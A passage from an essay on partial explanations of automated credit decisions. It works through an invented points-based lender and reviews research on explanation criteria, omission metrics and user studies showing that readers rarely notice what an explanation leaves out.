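| A: default, postcode | Cards, income | Cards 40, income 5, both 20 | Passes |
| A: six cards | Default, postcode, income | Default 55 | Fails |
| B: six cards | Postcode, income | Both 45, but postcode alone 55 | Fails |
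| B: six cards, income | Postcode | Postcode 55 | Fails |
| B: six cards, postcode | Income | Income 35 | Passes |

A's notice, which lists the default and the six cards, passes. The sentence about three cards fails if we read it as giving the cards as the reason for the refusal, because A would have got the loan without the default, even with six cards.

B's case shows why the rule covers every subset. Removing the postcode and income together leaves B's score at 45, still a refusal, because the income adds 10 points and the postcode takes 10 away. Both look irrelevant when removed together, but removing the postcode alone raises the score to 55.

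American law lets the bank choose the comparison group, and that choice determines whether its notice to B lists cards and income or cards and postcode. Only the notice with the postcode passes the elimination rule. A regulator who adopted the rule could therefore stop the bank from using its choice of group to keep the postcode out of B's notice.

The test would not always work so well. For A, two different pairs of factors pass, and the bank could choose the pair without the postcode. The result also depends on the reference value. If the test removed B's income by raising it to the higher band, B would score 55, and the notice with cards and postcode would fail too. A logical proof of the kind Asher and colleagues discuss is stricter. The default and the six cards form such a proof, but the default and the postcode do not, because someone with both can still reach 50 with three cards and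 the higher income.

Testing real models would be much harder. With ten omitted features, there are 1,023 combinations to remove, and the number roughly doubles with each additional feature. In 2024, Sullivan knew of no experimental test for elimination. She suspects that LIME and SHAP would not reliably pass such a test, because small changes to the input can change their results a lot and researchers have built models whose most important feature these methods fail to show.

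### Advice is not a reason

Elimination tests whether an explanation gives the reasons for a decision. The sentence about three cards fails that test, but it is still the most useful thing the bank could tell A about reapplying, and A may want advice rather than reasons.

Sullivan says that these purposes call for different idealizations. Someone who wants to understand the refusal needs an explanation that matches the model, which can leave out how income and employment affect each other in real life if the model leaves this out too. Someone who wants to reverse the refusal needs to know what will happen in real life. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant changed jobs to earn more and lost her length of employment. The advice she followed was accurate about the model but didn't account for this effect of changing jobs. Sullivan adds that most methods for generating such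 advice do not attempt to model how one feature causes changes in another.

She accepts that advice may leave out the main reason for a decision, including a reason people can't change, such as race, as long as nobody presents the advice as the reason. She and Philippe Verreault-Julien have suggested calling such advice a recommendation so that it doesn't mislead people.

The bank might also send A several explanations at once. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds with incompatible assumptions because each captures something the other misses, and Sullivan suggests combining LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals in the same way. But someone has to decide how to weigh the explanations when they conflict. A may not understand how the default can take away more points than the cards when fixing the cards alone is enough. Sullivan suspects that these combinations are useful mainly to engineers and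 auditors.

### What readers infer from what is missing

Even a bank that names the right factors has limited control over what A concludes from them. Readers treat an explanation as something a person has chosen to tell them. The philosopher Paul Grice described the rules that people expect one another to follow in conversation. His two rules about quantity, listed in *Conversational Implicatures* (2025), are to give as much information as the purpose requires and to give no more than that. Because listeners expect speakers to follow these rules, they draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In an example from eCampusOntario's *Chapter 8*, someone asks whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litterbox, and hears "He fed the cat". The listener infers that Raj didn't clean the litterbox, although nobody said so. Grice called such an inference an implicature.

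*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the psychologist Denis Hilton's argument that explanations are conversations and should follow the rules of conversation. If the bank names the default and the six cards, A will probably infer that nothing else mattered much. If B reads only that a higher income would have been enough, B will probably infer that having six cards is fine. Experiments in *Inference from explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) suggest that people do draw conclusions of this general kind from a speaker's choice of which cause to cite.

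A bank can mislead people without lying to them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she says she has to work. If this is true but she knows she is going anyway, she has misled the person without lying. A lender's lawyer could likewise defend every statement in B's letter as true.

Listing everything can mislead too, because people draw conclusions from the extra facts. If the bank adds the postcode to A's notice to be thorough, A may suppose that moving house would help, when it would only raise A's score to 35. Martens and colleagues warn that overly complex explanations can also make people distrust good outputs.

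Grice's rules assume that the speaker is trying to help. The bank may just be filling in a form that has room for four reasons, so A treats a legal convention as if it were a remark from a helpful person.

### Judging an explanation by what its reader takes from it

If readers infer more than the words state, it seems reasonable to judge an explanation by what they end up believing. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) develops this idea mathematically. It starts with a listener who takes statements literally and a speaker who chooses the statement that would most help that listener act. It then adds a more realistic listener, who knows the speaker chose the statement on purpose and works out what that implies. If Alice explains her tan by saying she was in Rome, Bob can infer that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside.

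They measure how good an explanation $m$ is by how much it improves what the listener does:

$$\text{Goodness}(m) = \sum_{a} \pi_L(a \mid m)\,R(a) \;-\; \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{Prior}}(a)\,R(a)$$

Here $R(a)$ is the true value of action $a$, $\pi_L(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the listener takes $a$ after hearing the explanation, and $\pi_{\text{Prior}}(a)$ is the probability that they take it without the explanation. If the result is negative, it would have been better to give no explanation.

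Suppose getting the loan soon is worth 10 to A and waiting is worth nothing. Without an explanation, A has a 30% chance of closing three accounts and reapplying. After reading the notice about the default and the cards, A concludes that both need fixing and decides to wait, so the chance falls to 10%. The notice scores 1 − 3 = −2, although it is true and passes elimination. If the sentence about three cards raises the chance to 90%, it scores 9 − 3 = +6.

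People often want an explanation without having a particular decision to make. For these cases, Harding and colleagues replace the decision with a kind of game. The listener picks one factor to change and scores in all the circumstances that might have arisen where changing it would alter the outcome. This rewards people for learning how something works in general.

Judging explanations by their effect on readers risks rewarding pleasing stories. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, come closer to doing this than Harding and colleagues do. They aim for explanations that users find "good enough" by their own reasoning. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews, then instructed a language model to explain a fake-review detector's decisions in those terms. Then 166 people compared these explanations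 with highlighted words from the reviews. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

None of those measures shows whether the explanations match what the detector did, so a study of this kind can't distinguish clear explanations from false ones that people find agreeable. If people look for emotional language when they judge a review, an explanation that mentions it will probably satisfy them whether or not the detector used it. Naveed and colleagues are aware that free-form text can persuade people too much, and they make a good case against highlighted words, which often mean little to users.

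Harding and colleagues partly answer this with a formula in which an action's value depends on how things really are, not on how satisfied the listener feels. A pleasing story that leads A to fix the wrong thing therefore scores low. But the formula has no separate term for truth. Suppose the bank writes, falsely, that it refuses everyone with more than three cards. If A closes three accounts and gets the loan, the false sentence scores as well as the true one. A still has a false belief about the bank, which could matter later, for example if A advises a friend. Harding and colleagues also assume that the speaker knows the facts and wants only to help the listener, which may not be true of a lender.

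It makes sense to judge an explanation by what readers believe about the model after reading it, but only if someone also checks those beliefs against the model. Asking readers whether they are satisfied with the explanation doesn't test whether their beliefs are accurate.

### Four candidate criteria

The arguments so far suggest four requirements for a partial explanation: it should be true, be relevant to what the recipient needs, omit nothing that would change what the recipient should do, and make its scope visible. The table applies these requirements to A and B, supposing both want to get a loan next time.

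| Explanation | True | Relevant | No omission that changes what to do | Visible scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: default and six cards | Yes | Partly | No: fixing either is enough | No |
| A: three cards would have been enough | Yes | Yes | No: income must not fall | No |
| B: a higher income would have been enough | Yes | Yes | No: three cards would also be enough | No |

**Truth** rules out blaming "employment stability" when the bank's model doesn't use it, but it doesn't rule out any of these three explanations. It also allows a developer to use a false approximation privately to find a true statement, as long as the applicant is told only the true statement. For example, a straight line fitted between three and six cards is badly wrong at zero cards, but the developer can still use it to find the true statement "Going from six cards to three would raise your score." The bank should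 then check the statement on the real model, which takes only one more calculation.

**Relevance** depends on the need. A's notice mentions the default, so it is more relevant to disputing the refusal than to reversing it. But this criterion applies only to what an explanation contains, so the sentence about B's income easily meets it.

All three explanations fail because they **omit facts that would change what people do**. A should close three accounts now, but would probably wait after reading the notice. B might spend a year trying to earn more when closing three accounts would have been enough. In a real example from Rudin, COMPAS scores leave out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, but she thinks many of them may not know this. A judge who assumes the score already includes the crime's seriousness will give it too little weight, a mistake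 that one extra sentence would prevent.

The action criterion gives almost the opposite results from elimination. A's notice passes elimination but still leads A to do the wrong thing. The sentence about three cards fails elimination, but adding a few words about A's income would make it good advice. Elimination suits people who want the reasons, while the action criterion suits people who have to decide what to do.

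The action criterion is weak because it relies on what A "should" do. That depends on A's plans, which the bank doesn't know, and almost any omission could matter to somebody. The bank can reasonably consider only the common purposes, reapplying and disputing, and only the facts it already has. It would still have to mention the default, because if that record is false, A should complain before doing anything else.

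**Visible scope** means that readers can see what an explanation covers and what it leaves out. This can prevent false implicatures. If the speaker in the cat example had added "I don't know about the litterbox", nobody would have drawn the wrong conclusion. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) addresses the problem that clear explanations can lead people to overgeneralise. It proposes listing what an explanation conveys and what it leaves unspecified, then adding a second explanation to cover the gap. This second explanation should add new information at a different level of detail, without repeating or conflicting with the first.

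A vague warning such as "other factors may apply" would be of little use, because it is true of almost every decision and a lender could print it on every letter without changing anything else. A statement of scope should at least make clear whether any omitted factor could have reversed the decision by itself. The postcode could have done so for B but not for A, so the bank can leave it out of a letter to A about getting a loan. Experiments would have to test whether readers take in even a specific statement of this kind.

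The bank could meet all four criteria for A in a few lines: "We counted a recent default and your six credit cards against you. We would have approved you without the default, or with three cards, if nothing else had changed. Other factors also affected your score, but changing any one of them would not have been enough." A could use this letter to reapply or dispute the record, but an auditor would need far more information.

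B's letter could be even shorter: "We would have approved you with three cards, a higher income or a different postcode, all else being equal." A bank that penalises certain postcodes may be reluctant to put that in writing. If it left out the postcode, the letter would still help B get a loan, but B wouldn't have the one fact that might justify a complaint.

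## Can we measure how much an explanation leaves out?

The bank could leave the postcode out of B's letter without B finding out. Someone with access to the model could detect the omission, though, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much an explanation omits. If one of these measures worked well enough, a regulator could limit how much an explanation may omit.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

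For a surrogate, the obvious measure is how often it gives the same output as the model. Over $N$ applicants this is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\,[\,g(x_i) = f(x_i)\,]$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ is the surrogate, and the bracket counts 1 if they reach the same decision about applicant $x_i$ and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the bank builds a surrogate that copies its whole points table except the postcode deduction, and tests it on 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom live in the penalised postcode. The surrogate matches the bank's decision for the other 800. It also matches for 150 of the 200, who either have enough points to pass despite the deduction or, like A, would fail even without it. The remaining 50, including B, are refused only because of where they live. The surrogate approves all 50, so it agrees with the bank on 95% of applicants but is wrong about everyone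 refused because of their postcode.

The agreement figure depends heavily on which cases are averaged. If the bank refused 250 of the 1,000 applicants, agreement among those it refused is only 80%. An auditor who compared postcodes would expose the problem, finding 75% agreement in the penalised postcode and 100% everywhere else, but they would need to suspect that postcode mattered before making the comparison.

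Agreement is also easy to achieve when a model nearly always gives the same answer. If a bank's model approved 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approved everyone would agree with it 95% of the time without explaining any of its decisions. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a surrogate uses the same factors as the model, as with the surrogate that penalised a bank branch instead of a postcode.

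### Removing the named factors, or everything else

Another approach is to change the input and see what happens to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two such tests for models that classify text, where the explanation is a selection of words from the input:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability the model gives its predicted class $j$ given the whole input $x$. The selected words are $r$, and $x \setminus r$ is the input without them. Comprehensiveness should be high, because a model that relied on the selected words should lose confidence without them. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the model should be about as confident with the selected words alone as with the whole input.

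The invented bank scores applicants in points instead of probabilities, and a lower score makes a refusal firmer, so the subtractions are reversed. As before, removing a factor means resetting it to the reference applicant's value. Keeping only the two factors in A's notice, the default and the six cards, lowers A's score from 25 to 15, so sufficiency is 15 − 25 = −10. Resetting those two and keeping the rest raises the score from 25 to 70, so comprehensiveness is 70 − 25 = 45. Both results are good for the notice, because the named factors alone would have led to an even firmer refusal, and without them A would have passed easily.

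| Factors named to A | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Default, six cards, postcode | −20 | 55 |
| Default, six cards | −10 | 45 |
| Default, postcode | −5 | 40 |
| All four, including income | 0 | 35 |
| Six cards | 20 | 15 |

The explanation that omits nothing does worse on both tests than A's notice because it includes A's income, which counted in A's favour. The tests measure how strongly the named factors pushed towards the refusal, so an explanation can score better by leaving out whatever pushed the other way. An explanation that names only the cards comes last, although the advice about three cards is what A most needs to reapply.

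DeYoung and colleagues applied their tests to seven collections of text in which people had marked the passages that supported the right answer. They compared several ways of scoring words, including LIME, gradients (how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's representation) and attention (weights the model assigns to words). For one collection, reports of medical trials, attention scores matched the human markings far better than LIME scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But removing the words with the most attention barely changed the model's confidence, so its answer apparently didn't depend on the evidence with high attention scores.

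The two tests also gave conflicting results. In five of the seven collections, gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency. The differences were mostly small, so I wouldn't read much into any one of them, but a developer choosing between the two methods would get a different answer from each test. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim these are the best possible measures, and they say how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

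### What to put in place of a removed factor

To remove an applicant's income, the tester has to replace it with another value, and the choice of value can determine which explanation scores better. The next table gives the comprehensiveness of two possible notices to B. The averages are the ones the bank used earlier to choose B's principal reasons.

| Replacement for each named factor | Notice with cards and income | Notice with cards and postcode |
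|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's value | 5 | 25 |
| Average of all applicants | 14 | 20 |
| Average just above the pass mark | 18 | 12 |

The notice that mentions the postcode does better with either of the first two replacements, but the notice that hides it does better with the third. So the test that an auditor might use to check the bank allows the same freedom that American law gives the bank in choosing a comparison group.

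In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in image classifiers. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how quickly a model's output fell as they replaced the pixels that each method scored as most important. Across more than 2,000 images, the ranking changed substantially when they used different replacements, such as black, noise or the average colour. They also proved that the problem occurs even in a simple linear model, where the optimal group of methods depends on whether the tester replaces pixels with zero or adds random noise.

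A good replacement for the removed pixels should erase their information and still leave an image like those the model was trained on. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. The ones that removed information well produced strange images, and a model's output on a strange image may have little to do with the original image. With most replacements, the model still confidently recognised some object in an image made only of the replacement. The reverse test, which starts from an empty image and adds the important pixels back, gave more stable rankings, but about 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues' own replacement, which they compute separately for each model, eases the trade-off between removing information and avoiding strange images but does not eliminate it. They also warn that someone could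 choose a replacement to favour a particular method.

Work from 2026 doesn't suggest that researchers have settled on a standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that they measure faithfulness in "several inequivalent ways". One of these checks whether the contributions $\phi_i$ add up to the difference between the output for this case, $f(x)$, and the output for the starting point, $f(x')$:

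$$\sum_i \phi_i \approx f(x) - f(x')$$

Any method designed to have this property passes automatically. Both earlier attributions for A add up exactly, including the one that starts from B's score and leaves out the cards and the postcode.

### Facts that settle the decision whatever else is true

A stricter test is whether the decision stays the same under every possible replacement of the facts an explanation leaves out. The facts in a logical proof of the decision pass this test by definition. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call such a proof a sufficient reason if it contains no unnecessary facts.

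Darwiche and Hirth illustrate this with a college that admits anyone who has passed an entrance exam and meets at least one of three other conditions: having applied before, a high grade average, or work experience. Greg has passed the exam, applied before and worked, but has poor grades. His admission has two sufficient reasons. One is that he passed the exam and had applied before, and the other is that he passed the exam and has work experience. The complete reason joins the two with "or". Darwiche and Hirth allow a plain "because" only when there is one sufficient reason.

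Even a sufficient reason can hide a bias. A second college in their example requires applicants to pass the exam and meet one further condition, which can include coming from a rich town. Susan passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich town. The college can truthfully tell her that the exam and her grades guaranteed her place without mentioning that the exam and her hometown would have guaranteed it too, so someone looking for bias needs the complete reason.

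Sufficient reasons work surprisingly well for the invented bank. A's refusal has only one sufficient reason, which consists of the two factors in A's notice. B's refusal also has only one, but it consists of the six cards, the postcode and the lower income band. Whichever of the three the bank leaves out, some applicant who shares the other two would get the loan. A bank that had to state a sufficient reason would therefore have to include the postcode in B's letter, whichever comparison group it preferred. It would also have to include the income, which the elimination rule let it leave out.

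Measuring what an explanation leaves out is harder for real models. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes an admission decision with five sufficient reasons and warns that the number can grow exponentially. It gives a way to extract the complete reason quickly, but only from a classifier that someone has already turned into a suitable logical circuit. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out that for a neural network, even checking whether a given set of inputs is sufficient is NP-complete, which makes it very difficult for large networks.

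Sufficient reasons can also be very long. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth one, and the pass mark is 1,250. For someone with every feature, a sufficient reason has to name 251 of them, the first and any 250 others. But if we know only that someone has the first feature and toss a coin for each of the rest, they will almost certainly pass, because they need only 250 of the remaining 999 points.

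This suggests settling for a high probability. A set of stated facts $y$ about a case $x$ is a $\delta$-sufficient reason if

$$\Pr_{z}\,[\,\mathcal{M}(z) = \mathcal{M}(x)\,] \geq \delta$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $z$ is a case that shares the stated facts and has random values for everything else. In the example, the first feature alone reaches a probability of at least 0.999999. Subercaseaux and colleagues also imagine a bank customer who asks for a 95% reason for a refused loan. She would get a few facts about herself such that 95% of applicants who shared them would be refused too.

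The difficulty is deciding what "random" means. Suppose the bank tells B that the reasons were six cards and an income in the lower band. An applicant with both scores 55 points and gets a loan, unless they also have a recent default or live in the penalised postcode. If we toss a coin for each of those, the bank refuses 75% of such applicants. But the bank's averages imply that only 10% of its applicants have a recent default and 20% live in the postcode. If these are unrelated to each other and to the stated facts, the bank refuses 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%. The letter is therefore a fairly good explanation by the first calculation but a poor one by the second.

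*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) points out that adding a true fact can even lower the result. If the letter also mentions that B has no recent default, the result falls from 28% to 20%, although B now knows more. If the letter adds the postcode instead, the result rises to 100%.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines this kind of reason and its opposite, a contrastive reason, which is a set of factors that would probably reverse the decision if only they varied. If we replace B's postcode with that of a random applicant, B gets the loan 80% of the time. So the postcode is a good contrastive reason, even though it would predict a refusal poorly on its own. The definition leaves the distribution open, so whoever chooses it influences the result.

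Computing such probabilities exactly is hard even for linear models. Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient method for those models by accepting a small error, since a customer is unlikely to care whether her explanation holds for 95% or 94.9997% of applicants. They note that the difference may matter to the bank, because overstating the percentage could mislead the customer and cause legal trouble. For decision trees, which many people consider easy to interpret, the problem remains hard even if a small error is allowed.

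### Halpern and Pearl's partial explanations

What someone needs to hear also depends on what they already know. Halpern and Pearl (2008) build this into their definition of explanation in *Causes and Explanations*. They start with every situation a person considers possible after seeing the outcome. A fact explains the outcome if the person doesn't know it yet and it is a cause of the outcome in every one of those situations where it is true. The explanation must also contain nothing unnecessary.

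If the fact is a cause in only some of those situations, it is a partial explanation. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, call a fact $X = x$ an $\alpha$-partial explanation of an outcome $\phi$ if

$$P\big(\mathcal{C}^{\phi}_{X=x} \mid X = x\big) \geq \alpha$$

Here $\mathcal{C}^{\phi}_{X=x}$ is the set of possible situations left after we discard those where the fact is true but didn't cause the outcome. The formula therefore gives the probability that the stated fact explains what happened, given that the fact is true. Halpern and Pearl call this the goodness of the partial explanation.

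Halpern and Pearl use an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone notices that Victoria has a tan and hears that she went to the Canary Islands. That usually explains a tan, but it might have been cloudy there, and she might have gone to a tanning salon. They put the probability that it was sunny, given the trip and the tan, at 0.9. To see where such a figure could come from, imagine 120 trips like hers. On 90 of them, the sun shines and gives her a tan. The other 30 are cloudy, and on 10 of those she gets a tan from a salon. The trip caused 90 of her 100 tans, so the explanation's goodness is 90/100 = 0.9. "She went to the Canaries and it was sunny" would be a full explanation, with a goodness of 1.

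Halpern and Pearl also define explanatory power, which uses the probabilities from before anyone saw the tan. The trip causes a tan on 90 of all 120 trips, so its power is 0.75. (Eiter and Lukasiewicz use "explanatory power" to mean goodness instead.) Goodness and explanatory power can differ greatly. Oxygen is a very good partial explanation of a forest fire for someone who thinks there is a tiny chance that some other gas was involved, but it has almost no explanatory power because oxygen is nearly always present and forests rarely burn. A measure based only on correlation would wrongly treat a falling barometer as a powerful explanation of rain, whereas Halpern and Pearl give it zero because the barometer doesn't cause the rain.

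The simplest version of the theory assumes that the person knows how causes work and is unsure only about the facts. A, however, knows about the six credit cards but not how the bank scores them. Halpern and Pearl's more general definition covers this case by allowing an explanation to include information about how causes work. Their example is a man with lung cancer who worked in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job but not about asbestos needs to hear what the fibres do, while his job is the missing information for someone who already knows about asbestos. By this standard, an American notice that lists only "number of credit cards" tells A almost nothing new.

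A bank would find this theory hard to apply because it would have to know what each applicant believes and how likely the applicant considers each possibility. Goodness, explanatory power and the probability that the explanation is true can also rank explanations differently, and Halpern and Pearl offer no rule for weighing them against each other. Eiter and Lukasiewicz add that finding causes and explanations as the theory defines them is intractable in general, though they identify cases with simple causal structures where it is feasible.

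### From one counterfactual to all of them

Asher and colleagues collect every counterfactual that is true of the person into a complete local explanation, to stop a lender from hiding a bias behind just one of them. A letter to B that mentions only income covers one of the three single changes that would each have been enough for B to get the loan.

Such a count has an advantage over agreement and removal tests because it gets worse whenever the bank omits a way to reverse the decision, and it doesn't require anyone to choose an average applicant. But it depends on a complete list of ways to reverse the decision, which the bank may not have. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual and finds that nearly all existing methods produce the same type.

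Listing the conditions that have to stay the same can make an explanation complicated. In an example from Asher and colleagues, a woman would have got a loan if her income had been €100,000, but not if she also had a conviction for fraud. She would still have got it if a court had then overturned the conviction and she had received a medal. Asher and colleagues count how many times the decision flips as such details are added, and use the count to measure how complex an explanation has to be. If the decision flips only once in every direction, a complete local explanation also describes how the model treats everyone else. With more flips, the advice depends on more conditions that the applicant can't see.

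For a model with hundreds of features, the complete list would be far too long to read, so Asher and colleagues don't ask the bank to send all of it. They call an explanation fair and adequate if it resolves whatever puzzled the person who asked and reveals every prejudicial factor that affected them. The person may have been puzzled because they overlooked a factor or were wrong about how one counted.

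They then ask how hard it would be to get such an explanation from a reluctant bank. If the applicant can only ask for another explanation, the bank can send irrelevant ones until it runs out, and the number of rounds can grow exponentially. Getting a useful explanation is still hard if she can ask about particular changes. But if she can state which facts about her should have been enough, and the bank has to correct her or add what is missing, the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the length of the answer. For example, B could write, "I have no recent default and a reasonable income, so why did you refuse me?" The bank would have to reply with the cards or the postcode, and B could challenge it again. All this assumes that the bank answers truthfully, which someone would have to enforce.

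### Equal scores for unequal omissions

Counting counterfactuals gives every omission the same weight. A letter to B that mentions the cards and the income covers two of the three changes, as does one that mentions the cards and the postcode, but only the second gives B a reason to suspect discrimination. Similarly, the removal tests rank A's notice far above the sentence about three cards, whether A wants to dispute the default or borrow money next month.

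We could add weights, so that the bank's explanation scored worse for leaving out the postcode than for leaving out the income. But the weights can't be worked out from the model, because they depend on what the recipient wants to do and on which factors the law or the public considers unacceptable. Harding and colleagues' formula scores an explanation by its effect on the listener, but someone must first put a value on each thing the listener might do.

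That is a good reason for regulators not to rely on a minimum score. A rule requiring 95% agreement would have accepted the surrogate that was wrong about all 50 people the bank refused because of their postcode. A regulator could instead list sensitive factors and require lenders to mention one whenever changing it alone would have reversed a refusal. For the invented bank, checking the postcode this way takes one extra calculation per applicant.

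## Do people notice what an explanation leaves out?

Measures of omission are little help to B, who has only the bank's letter. In experiments, most readers could not tell what had been left out. If readers like B could, partial explanations would be fairly safe, because people would know when to ask for more.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested separately how well people understand an explanation and how well they notice its gaps. Their study, *Can Users Correctly Interpret Machine Learning Explanations and Simultaneously Identify Their Limitations?*, later appeared as *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them explanations of a model that predicts whether someone has a high risk of a disease. Each participant saw a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall,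 a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary, a counterfactual, and the model itself. The models were either a short equation or a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), which are simple enough that the explanations matched them exactly, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused any false conclusions participants drew.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed how much the model relied on body mass index and insulin, and the other statement claimed that raising both would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The bars showed how much each feature mattered but not in which direction, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

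Participants judged the answerable statements correctly 85% of the time for the map, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. Random answers would have been right a third of the time. They did much worse on the open statements. Their best result was 39%, for the counterfactual, and the other three were significantly lower. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but on average participants chose it for fewer than two, which is less often than if they had answered at random.

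### Easy explanations and misplaced confidence

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading. Participants rated the map and the bar chart easiest to understand and read their stated content most accurately, but often read too much into them. The comparison between the map and the counterfactual supports this conclusion well. For the decision tree, both were paired with a statement that neither could settle, that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors. Participants realised this more often with the counterfactual. The model itself fits the pattern less well. Participants found it the hardest of the four explanations to understand, yet they did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the map or the bar chart.

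Some participants may have answered from general knowledge. Many people have heard that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, so they could have agreed with the statement about BMI and insulin without misreading the bar chart. They would still have failed to notice that the chart couldn't show whether the statement was true. A could easily do the same with a common belief about credit cards.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 72 for the answerable statements and 67 for the open ones, so they were only slightly less confident about the open statements, which they got wrong far more often. For the bar chart and the model itself, people who thought they could settle an open statement were significantly more confident than those who realised they couldn't. Xuan and colleagues found no significant difference for the map and the counterfactual.

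Participants who did well on the answerable statements were not significantly better at noticing gaps in the explanation, which the open statements tested. More educated participants did better on both kinds of statement, but those with a technical background did better only on the answerable ones.

People can also feel that they understand a model when they don't. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, most of us think we know how a zip works until someone asks us to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers online. The participants, who had no technical training, tried to work out how a model behaved in general from SHAP-based explanations of single cases. After the researchers examined their understanding, participants felt they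 understood the model less well. So if the bank just asks applicants whether its letters are clear, the answers will probably be too favourable.

Professionals make similar mistakes. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) cites two studies of data scientists. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that they widely misused tools for interpreting models, and Collaris and colleagues (2022) found that their expectations of feature attributions did not consistently match the assumptions behind the methods. The bank's developer may therefore need a statement of scope as much as A does, although the developer has the model and can check the explanation against it.

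### What readers put in the gaps

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that the false conclusions arise because people explain the behaviour of machines much as they explain one another's, by imagining an actor with its own view of the situation. They draw on psychological research into how people explain human behaviour.

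The main example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car was going too fast when it hit a bump, and it left the road. A full explanation in everyday terms would include how the software represented the sign, what caused that representation (the sign, the camera and the debris), and the bump, which affected the outcome but not the representation. It would also include a contrast, such as what would have happened with a clean camera.

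Jacovi and colleagues found that each of several common explanation methods omits at least one of these parts. Readers then fill in what is missing themselves. Suppose a model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and a feature attribution highlights "Mexican". One reader may assume that the model treats the word as a nationality and imagine "Indian" in its place, while another may assume that the model treats it as a type of food and imagine "fish". They will expect different behaviour from the model on other reviews, and they can't tell from the highlighting who is right.

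The same thing could happen with A's attribution. A might explain the points lost for six credit cards by supposing that the bank thinks people with many cards are careless with money. This explanation fits A's case, but it wrongly implies that having no cards would be best.

Jacovi and colleagues give a conceptual analysis and did not test readers. They count an explanation as successful if it gives the reader a coherent picture, meaning one that further observations of the system do not contradict, whether or not it is correct. This seems reasonable for a developer, who can run the model on thousands of cases and will soon find a contradiction. It is a weak test for A, who sees one decision and could believe the story about careless people for years. A would discover the mistake only by closing all six accounts and being refused again.

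They recommend supplying the missing parts and letting people question the system until no contradictions remain. That assumes people will notice a contradiction when the system gives them better information.

### Nine people and three charts

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tested this in interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. The interviewees considered an applicant, Alex, who had asked for a higher credit limit. A neural network had scored Alex at 31, and he needed 50. The interviewees saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves for Alex, one at a time. With each one, they had to say which factors had the biggest impact, whether a certain factor had raised or lowered the score, which way the score would move if that factor increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50.

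None of the three explanations can answer all four questions. The table shows how many interviewees inferred an answer from an explanation that couldn't support it.

| Explanation | Biggest impact | Raised or lowered the score | Effect of an increase | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Can answer | Can answer | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Can answer |
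| ICE curves | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | Can answer | Can answer |

The interviewees generally found the answer when an explanation contained it, but rarely concluded that it was missing when it wasn't there. Instead, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that. Seven assumed that the factors in the counterfactual must be the most important ones. All nine judged importance from the ICE curves, for example by picking the steepest, and assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other applicants.

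The steepest curve can be a very poor guide to what caused a decision, because it shows what would happen if the person's situation changed. In the invented credit model, B's steepest curve is for a recent default, which would lower B's score from 45 to 15. But B has no default, so a default had nothing to do with the refusal, which is what B wants to understand.

People can make the opposite mistake at least as easily, by reading advice into an attribution. Suppose applicant C differs from B only in having no credit cards. The two applicants' attributions are identical.

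| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
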